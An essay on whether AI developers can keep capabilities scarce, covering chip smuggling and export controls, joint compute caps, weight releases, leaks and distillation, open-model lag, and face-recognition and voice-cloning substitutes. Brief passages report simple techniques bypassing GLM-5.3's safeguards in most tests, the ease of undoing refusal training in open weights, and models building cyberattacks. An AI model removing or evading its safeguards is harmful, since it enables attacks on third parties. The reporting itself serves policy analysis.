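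Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, illustrates the difficulty. In late 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company three weeks later, and Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. It had no customers, no record of running data centres and $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. It then secured the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The suppliers needed no export licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

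Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Lundbeck dealt with a similar problem by cutting its distributors to one and reviewing every order. That would be much harder for Nvidia, which sells through server makers and cloud companies worldwide.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, Huang said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also described new compliance posts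 and a tool called Fleet Intelligence, meant to help detect diverted chips, but wrote that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

He did not say how many chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question left open. For scale, a billion dollars buys around 33,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, slightly more than the worked example's training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Smuggled chips also stay useful for longer than smuggled drugs, because a chip can train models for years, while a prison can use a vial of pentobarbital only once, before it expires.

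Until recently, a Chinese company could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

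The controls still have gaps. McGuire notes that American sellers can supply the US subsidiaries of Chinese firms without a licence, and that one such subsidiary, Aivres, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. He expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. Controls probably work better here, at the top of the supply chain, because very few companies make such machines, and a large machine that needs regular servicing is much harder to smuggle than a server.

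Export controls can make an American developer's restraint last longer by slowing competitors in China, but they don't affect its American competitors, who can buy or rent as many chips as they can afford.

### Compute as a basis for joint restraint

People who think scarce compute gives developers control can accept nearly all of this. Compute still determines who leads, because leading takes thousands of experiments, and who can run very many copies of a model. Kaplan, whose disclosure did much to lower estimates of training compute, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A few firms acting together might therefore slow progress at the frontier, though none of them can do so alone.

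In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the forecasting group AI Futures Project propose that developers regularly disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety work and research into greater capabilities. Independent auditors would check the figures, and developers would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that if the plan started in January 2027 with a 15% cap, it would cause a one-year delay to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors at great speed. They think a year is probably too little and should be used to build a stronger international regime.

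The plan avoids the main weakness of one firm's moratorium because it requires only that the developers with the most compute slow down together, not that any particular capability stay expensive. They also lose less than they would by shutting down, because they can sell the freed capacity to customers. Anthropic has moved some way towards the first half of the plan. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published figures on how it allocates its compute and said it would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

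Some critics doubt that anyone could check such an arrangement across borders. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, argues that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that enforcing it would mean surveillance of computing worldwide. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow development jointly, but warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", Quartz reported.

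Cloud companies' ownership of chips weakens any single developer's control, but it makes a developer's account of its computing use easier to check. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company records how many it supplied and for how long, and an auditor can compare those records with the developer's own. Drug makers had no comparable second record, and they often learned from court papers or the press that a prison had their product. A cloud company's records don't show what a customer was computing, though, so an auditor would still need access to the developer's systems to distinguish research from serving customers.

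Developers could also limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan supports shared limits but objects to relying on pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index because of improvements in later training. A limit on pre-training alone would push developers to do more later training, so Anthropic favours testing what the finished models can do.

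As the compute needed for a given capability falls, any joint scheme that leaves smaller users of compute unmonitored will work only for a limited time. backslashN raised this worry about Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to be dangerous. Nesov replied that much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, inspectors who began by watching for training runs of 10²⁶ operations would, two years later, have to watch for runs of about 3 × 10²⁴ to catch the same capability. About 800 H100s can complete a run of that size in 100 days, and a mid-sized company can rent that many.

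## Copying: model weights that are released, stolen or imitated

A compute shortage holds back only those who have to train a model themselves. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the training, and copying the weights costs almost nothing.

An execution uses up the drug, so someone has to make more for the next one. Indiana's six vials of pentobarbital were no help to any other state. Model weights, by contrast, are files that can be copied. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under an hour and a half. The sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make further copies that work just as well.

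The drug industry's nearest equivalent to releasing model weights would be publishing the recipe for thiopental. But using the recipe takes a factory, while running the weights takes only computers, which many companies rent out by the hour.

### One copy is enough

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban accounts or recall it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that even refusal training, which remains in the published weights, is often easy to undo.

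Easy copying also increases the effect of one supplier abandoning a moratorium. The Texas pharmacy that made pentobarbital supplied one state, and only as much as it could produce, but a developer that publishes weights supplies everyone. Suppose five developers have the same capability, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its weights private for a year. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten developers, it is about 35%.

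In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 was also strong at this work, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if open weights look dangerous. But they also quote the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

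Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported. Defenders can use the months before an open model catches up with Mythos, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in concluding that progress in open models has made it pointless to argue about restricting Mythos.

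A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release, and it can happen even if every developer keeps its promise.

### From GPT-2 to current policies

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to hold back a language model's weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version with 124 million weights, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a medium version in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each size. OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Its policy director,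 Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. But Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replication from Brown University while OpenAI was still withholding its own. *OpenGPT-2* pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

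OpenAI therefore kept a model of this size from the public for at least six months, but not for the full nine. Persuasion partly explains the delay. Leahy, the AI company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington all held back large models of their own. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without a release. If the model was fairly harmless, its staged release is weak evidence that staging prevents harm.

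Replicating a model is much cheaper now. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since matched it in three hours for about $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the sixfold yearly gain estimated for frontier models.

In February 2023, Meta gave researchers limited access to LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to those who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Replicating GPT-2 had taken other groups months, whereas people who downloaded LLaMA needed no expertise in training models.

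The year before, Stability AI had first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That leak only brought forward a release the company had planned, while Meta had meant to choose who received LLaMA. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

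Policies on releasing weights now vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their frontier models, and organisations must register with them to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. OpenAI does publish some other models, including gpt-oss in August 2025 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated and rejected a ban that summer.

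The leading Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, but not always on launch day. Willison noted that Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own servers in July 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a staged release like GPT-2's, but much shorter.

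### Four routes around withheld weights

Theft is the route a developer can do most to prevent. A thief has to take the files from the developer's own machines, by breaking in or with an insider's help, so the developer can limit who has access and how fast data leaves its network. Larger files take longer to steal under such a limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which would take 26 days to copy over a connection capped at ten megabits a second. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 was partly meant to improve this kind of security. A government that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so a theft might supply one user and leave everyone else without the model, and the developer might never find out.

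In a leak, someone who is allowed to have the weights passes them on. Meta had only a licence to prevent this, and unlike Lundbeck it had no repeat orders to refuse. A developer can avoid this risk by letting outsiders use the model only on its own servers. After a leak, it can do little except ask websites to delete their copies, as Meta did.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, doesn't require the weights. The imitator sends the model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. Any customer might do this, so a developer that keeps its weights private but sells access is still exposed. It can forbid the practice in its terms, close accounts whose traffic looks like data collection, and show users less of the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures only slow an imitator down, because the answers that honest customers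 pay for are also good training material. Withholding general release works better, since the imitator then has nothing to query.

In April 2026 the White House claimed in a memorandum that distilled models appear to match the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. Lebovic's point is plausible, because a developer can start from another model's answers and improve on them with its own training.

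A withholding firm has the least control over independent development. It can keep its methods secret and ask other developers to hold back, as OpenAI did with Leahy. Kimi K3 may be a recent example of independent development. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, attributes the model to good execution in known areas such as data and algorithms, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. Outsiders can rarely tell how much distillation also contributed to a model like this.

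The leading open-weight models of 2026 all came from developers that chose to publish their own work. Better security would not have prevented those releases, though it might prevent the theft or leak of a more dangerous model.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long withholding weights keeps a capability scarce. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on an index that combines many general tests, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

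The gap in cybersecurity was wider, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's index, which uses only cybersecurity tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

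AISI ran its own cybersecurity tests in July, comparing models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeated the network comparison with newer models and harder networks.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
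| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| New simulated networks, December 2026 (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, to the release of the weights |

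Part of the difference between a lag of three months and one of six or seven comes from when it was measured. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind at its release in August. By October the lag had grown by two months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available to replace it as the best open model.

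The lag also depends on what each developer chooses to train for. Kimi K3 came third on a leading general index, but Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on British and American government cyber tests, while top US models averaged 76.2%. A firm that withholds one dangerous ability therefore needs to know how rivals score on that ability, because a general average could mislead it.

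The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so scores on public tests probably understate the lag.

Forecasts that the gap will close have not done well so far. In *Prediction*, Dborin looked at the gap on one popular index and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that day. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026, but AISI's December results suggest that it has stayed about the same since.

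These figures probably understate how long a capability stays scarce when a developer withholds the whole model. Raschka measures from the date the public can use a closed model, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders also cannot distil from a private model.

### Copying is cheap, but is running the model?

Copying a large model is much cheaper than running it. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which cost about a million dollars to buy. Few criminals will set up that much hardware themselves, but GLM-5.3 fits on a single server with eight H100s.

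But users don't have to buy the chips, because many firms run open models for paying customers. AISI calculated the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens (fragments of words) at the developers' advertised prices. It was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as the closed models it resembled.

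A real attack can cost more and still be affordable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

A hosting firm can monitor its customers and turn some away, much as a closed developer can. But there are many hosting firms, and a customer refused by all of them can rent chips and load the weights itself. These users need only one willing seller, as did the states that sought pentobarbital.

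Running costs still limit anyone who wants thousands of copies at once, but they limit smaller users less as small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

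## Substitutes from rivals: face recognition and voice cloning

If a company withholds a product, users may be able to use a rival's version instead of obtaining a copy. Other companies had been selling face recognition to American police for years when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted or ended their own sales in June 2020. When OpenAI announced a voice-cloning model in March 2024 and withheld it, anyone with a credit card could already clone a voice on another company's website.

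### Measuring substitution

The substitution rate is one measure of how far substitutes undo a refusal. It is the share of refused demand that others serve at similar quality and price, where refused demand includes only customers who would have bought from the withholding firm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm supplying face recognition to 200 police departments stops selling to police. A year later, 120 of those departments have a rival's product that is about as accurate and costs about as much, 30 have one that is worse or more expensive, and 50 have none. The substitution rate, the share of former customers with a comparable replacement, is 120/200, or 60%.

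The firm's share of the market matters as much as the rate. If that share was m and the substitution rate is s, the part of the market that has lost a comparable product is

m × (1 − s)

In the example, this is 10% × 40%, or 4% of departments, and only 2.5% have no face recognition at all. A firm with a tenth of the market can remove at most that tenth, even if none of its customers finds a substitute.

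The rate also depends on what one counts and when. If the 120 departments that switched had run 9,000 of the 10,000 searches the firm handled each month, the rate by searches is 90%. If only 40 departments had signed a new contract one month after the firm left, the rate by customers at that point was 20%.

As with execution drugs, users' standards differ. A fraudster trying to fool a grandparent over the phone doesn't need as good a voice clone as a film studio does.

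Nobody seems to have measured the substitution rate for either technology, partly because sellers rarely publish full customer lists. The available evidence is indirect and covers who else was selling, how much of the market the withholding firms had, and whether use kept growing.

### Face recognition after June 2020

IBM acted first when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced its exit from face recognition in a letter to Congress on 8 June. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest such step yet by a large technology firm. Krishna also asked for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic police should use the technology, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

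Amazon announced its one-year pause two days later, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. Fortune (2020) reported that civil rights groups and some Amazon investors had been pressing the company to stop selling Rekognition, its face recognition product, to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon disputed the test. Microsoft made a similar pledge on 11 June.

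The police lost little from Amazon's pledge. Before the pledge, Biometric Update reported that Rekognition's customer page had listed only one local law-enforcement agency, the Washington County Sheriff's Office. *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Orlando's police had tried the product and let the contract lapse in June 2018. They began a second trial but abandoned it in 2019. Other departments may have used Rekognition without appearing on the page, and TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* called the number of police users unclear.

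Microsoft gave up even less current business. When its president, Brad Smith, announced the pledge, he said the company was not selling face recognition to American police. But it had already refused a California police department's request for real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, Biometric Update reported.

The specialist suppliers stayed in the market, including NEC of Japan, Idemia of France, and DataWorks Plus, an American company that builds search systems for police mugshot collections. So did Clearview AI, a New York start-up. Amazon's customers had to supply their own photographs for Rekognition to search, whereas Clearview had collected about three billion from social media and other websites. For a detective trying to identify a stranger with no criminal record, Clearview was probably a better tool than the one Amazon withdrew. In January 2020 the New York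 Times reported that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the previous year.

Police use seems to have grown after the pledges, though there is no national count. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. The company's own figure shows that a large supplier kept operating, but we can't tell from it how many of those searches would otherwise have gone to Amazon.

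Mistaken matches also kept leading to arrests. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed wrongful-arrest suits over such matches in Maryland in April 2026 and in Florida in June.

A substitute can also be an add-on to a product that does something else. Kimery (2026), in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data*, reported that in September 2026 the software company Vidizmo was offering to run face recognition on data exported from Flock's number-plate cameras. Police departments that buy it could add face recognition to cameras they already have without asking Flock.

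### What the face-recognition pledges left out

In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon did not say why, the Associated Press reported. The pause was still in the May 2026 service terms of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, but it covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing persons.

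The same document sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publicly disclose its use. These rules would have little purpose if the pause covered every such agency. The pause most likely applies to city and county police but allows use by federal investigators, a reading supported by the terms' citation of an FBI statement as a model disclosure.

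The FBI had tried Rekognition before Amazon's pledge. In January 2024 the Justice Department listed an FBI project using Rekognition, then in its "initiation" phase, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Computer Weekly calls the project Project Tyr. Rekognition can also find objects and text in pictures, and neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to face recognition. The disclosure therefore shows federal use of the product, but not of the face recognition feature that Amazon restricted.

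Police could also benefit from Rekognition through another company. Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* reports that Amazon exempted several organisations that fight trafficking and child abuse, including Marinus Analytics, which sells investigative tools to law enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later listed Marinus, Thorn (also exempt) and Clearview among the services that federal law-enforcement agencies used between 2019 and 2022. The ACLU complained that Amazon's pause was too short and ignored Ring, its doorbell-camera business, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year* (2020).

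A former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, alleges in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies letting police use face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

In November 2026 the Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, reported that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in order to use Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post's summary, *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, includes Amazon's response that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. Amazon's pause on police use would not apply to a military. But if Amazon does not look at what its customers run, it has to enforce the pause by knowing who they are, and it may miss a police search that comes through an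 intermediary.

Microsoft wrote a broader rule for the United States. Its documentation repeats the 2020 pledge in a warning to customers, barring use "by or for" American police departments, which also covers contractors, until the country has strong regulation grounded in human rights. Other customers must register to use features that Microsoft classes as limited access, including face identification. Police in other countries may apply, but Microsoft forbids law enforcement anywhere from running real-time face recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings.

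IBM's exit also had limits. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract of about $70 million to develop a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitments, which covered general-purpose products.

| Company | Decision in June 2020 | Latest known position | Uses outside the restriction |
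|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose face recognition | Contract for a British government matching system, reported in 2023 | Systems that IBM does not class as general-purpose |
| Amazon | Paused police use for one year | Indefinite pause, in force in May 2026 | Missing persons, armed forces and probably federal investigators |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police until strong regulation exists | Ban remains in its product documentation | Approved customers, including some police abroad |

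### Voice Engine and other withheld speech models

OpenAI's Voice Engine needs 15 seconds of someone's speech to imitate that person reading any text. During training, it learned to predict the sounds different speakers make when reading a given passage. It produces new speech by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until the result resembles the sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model needs no extra training for each speaker. Cloning another voice therefore takes little more than another short recording.

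OpenAI built the model in late 2022 and began selling products based on it in 2023. It powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September and a text-to-speech service for developers from November. Both offered only preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors. The company withheld only the ability to make a new voice from a customer's recording, which was closer to suppressing an ability than to withholding a whole model.

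A few partners did get that function, including HeyGen, which translates videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and doctors who used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also added a hidden marker to trace the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

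Microsoft and Meta had already withheld similar models. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second sample, but did not release it. They announced VALL-E 2 in 2024 and said they had no plans to put it into a product. Meta announced Voicebox, which needed only a two-second sample, in June 2023 and kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse. Both companies published papers explaining their methods, which gave other developers part of what they needed to build similar models.

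Fortune (2024) noted that start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced a preview of the tool it was withholding. ElevenLabs had opened its service to the public in January 2023, and its cheapest plan with voice cloning cost about $5 a month. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, and that it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

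People could also download a voice-cloning model and run it themselves. In September 2023, a small company called Coqui published the weights of XTTS, which could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Its licence forbade commercial use without permission. Coqui announced in January 2024 that it was closing, but people kept downloading and using the model.

### How the voice restrictions loosened

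More than a year after the preview, OpenAI still had not released Voice Engine, according to BGR. Its newer speech models offered only preset voices, though the company planned to allow custom ones, The Decoder reported. By December 2025, OpenAI was offering "broader access" to custom voices, but still only to eligible customers, according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025).

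That restriction remains, and a customer who wants to clone a voice must apply through OpenAI's sales team. Each organisation may create at most 20 voices. The speaker must record a set sentence of consent, and the system checks that the voice in that recording matches the sample. OpenAI lets any customer of its developer service create a voice from a written description, but forbids descriptions that ask for a named person's voice.

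OpenAI has therefore moved from a small preview to restricted access. In 2024 it wrote that any broad release should include a check that speakers were knowingly contributing their voices, and the consent recording now does roughly that. Someone could get past the check by faking the consent sentence with another company's software, but that person would already have a cloning tool and little need for OpenAI's.

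Microsoft's position on speech models has been less consistent. While keeping VALL-E private, it sold a voice-cloning service to approved customers who supplied recorded consent. In August 2025 it published a speech model, VibeVoice, for anyone to download. Within weeks it disabled the project's page, saying people had used the model in ways it had not intended, but others had already copied it. Meta never published Voicebox, but in 2025 it bought PlayAI, the start-up behind the commercial voice-cloning service PlayHT.

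In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined the safeguards of six voice-cloning services. It found that four of them, PlayHT, ElevenLabs, Speechify and Lovo, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had consented. A user could upload somebody else's voice and tick a box claiming the right to clone it. Descript and Resemble AI made this harder. The test helps show how easily a refused user could switch, because a fraudster needs only one service with weak checks.

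Figures on fraud are much less informative. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total includes text messages, emails and calls from people using their own voices, and it leaves out the many scams that victims never report. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries by McAfee, which sells security software, one in four said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. But victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned, and several respondents may have had the same acquaintance in mind. Nobody can use these numbers to estimate how much fraud, if any, OpenAI's restraint prevented.

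### Market share, quality and lag

Of the three companies that restricted face recognition, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, none seems to have led the market for police systems. Police departments mostly bought from specialists, so m in the formula was small, and the pledges could not have removed much of the supply even if s had been zero.

OpenAI's position in voice cloning was different because it had never offered cloning to general customers, so it had no existing market share to withdraw. Its potential market through ChatGPT was very large, but people looking for a cloning tool could already use ElevenLabs or its competitors. By withholding the feature, OpenAI could mainly affect people who would have tried cloning only if it had appeared in a product they used every day.

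The substitutes were good enough for most purposes. In 2019 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, NEC's face-recognition software was among the most accurate, while Amazon did not take part. So few outsiders could use Voice Engine that no good public comparison with other voice-cloning software exists. But in a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of voices cloned with commercial software to be human, compared with 62% of real voices.

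Rivals had little or no lag in both cases. Police could already buy face recognition from other firms before June 2020. ElevenLabs opened its service within a few months of OpenAI building Voice Engine, and had been selling voice cloning for about 14 months when OpenAI previewed its model. Open-weight voice models also arrived within about a year of Voice Engine. The lag for general-purpose models has recently been longer, at least three to seven months, probably because a good voice model costs far less to train.

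Some rivals also held back, but not those whose withdrawal would have cut off supply. Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM within three days, and Google had declined to sell general-purpose face recognition since 2018. All four had much larger businesses than face recognition. Clearview, whose main product was face recognition for investigators, kept selling. Voice-cloning start-ups also continued when Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI held back their own systems.

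Body cameras are a partial exception. Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to put face recognition on them, on the advice of its ethics board. At least one smaller maker tried to sell body cameras with face recognition, but they did not become common in the United States over the next few years. Axon's decision probably contributed, because its customers would have had to replace their cameras and video storage systems to get the feature elsewhere. But the decision did not last, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that checked passers-by against a watch list of about 7,000 people.

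### Why refuse if others will sell?

A company may refuse because it does not want to take part in a harmful use, whether or not its refusal changes the outcome. Krishna made roughly this argument when he wrote that IBM would not "condone" face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The test of such a refusal is whether the company's own product has stopped serving the use it condemns, so a high substitution rate does not count against it. Microsoft's ban on use "by or for" American police fits the argument fairly well, while Amazon's narrower wording fits it less well because it leaves room for federal agencies and intermediaries.

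The usual objection to withholding a product is that when a careful seller withdraws, customers are left with careless ones. Voice cloning provides some evidence for this. OpenAI required a matching consent recording, while four of the six services in the Consumer Reports test required little more than ticking a box. In face recognition, AWS's terms require trained reviewers and public disclosure, which a police department might avoid by turning to another vendor. But selling more widely would help only if buyers preferred the stricter product. An honest audiobook publisher might, but a fraudster would still choose the service with the weakest checks.

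A refusal might also slow adoption, even when substitutes exist. Some customers will put off buying if the alternative costs more, requires a new system or comes from a company they distrust. Axon's case supports this more than the June 2020 pledges do, since its customers faced real switching costs. Withholding voice cloning would probably reduce casual misuse by people who would not look for a specialist service. ChatGPT's large audience makes this plausible, but no one has measured it.

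Finally, a company can hold back hoping to prompt rules that bind its competitors. If this worked, it would solve the problem of substitutes directly. Amazon asked Congress to act within a year, and Microsoft made its pledge depend on a law. Democratic lawmakers introduced a federal moratorium bill later in June 2020. But the protests over George Floyd's killing and a newly reported wrongful arrest in Detroit also put pressure on them, so the companies' pledges deserve only limited credit for the bill.

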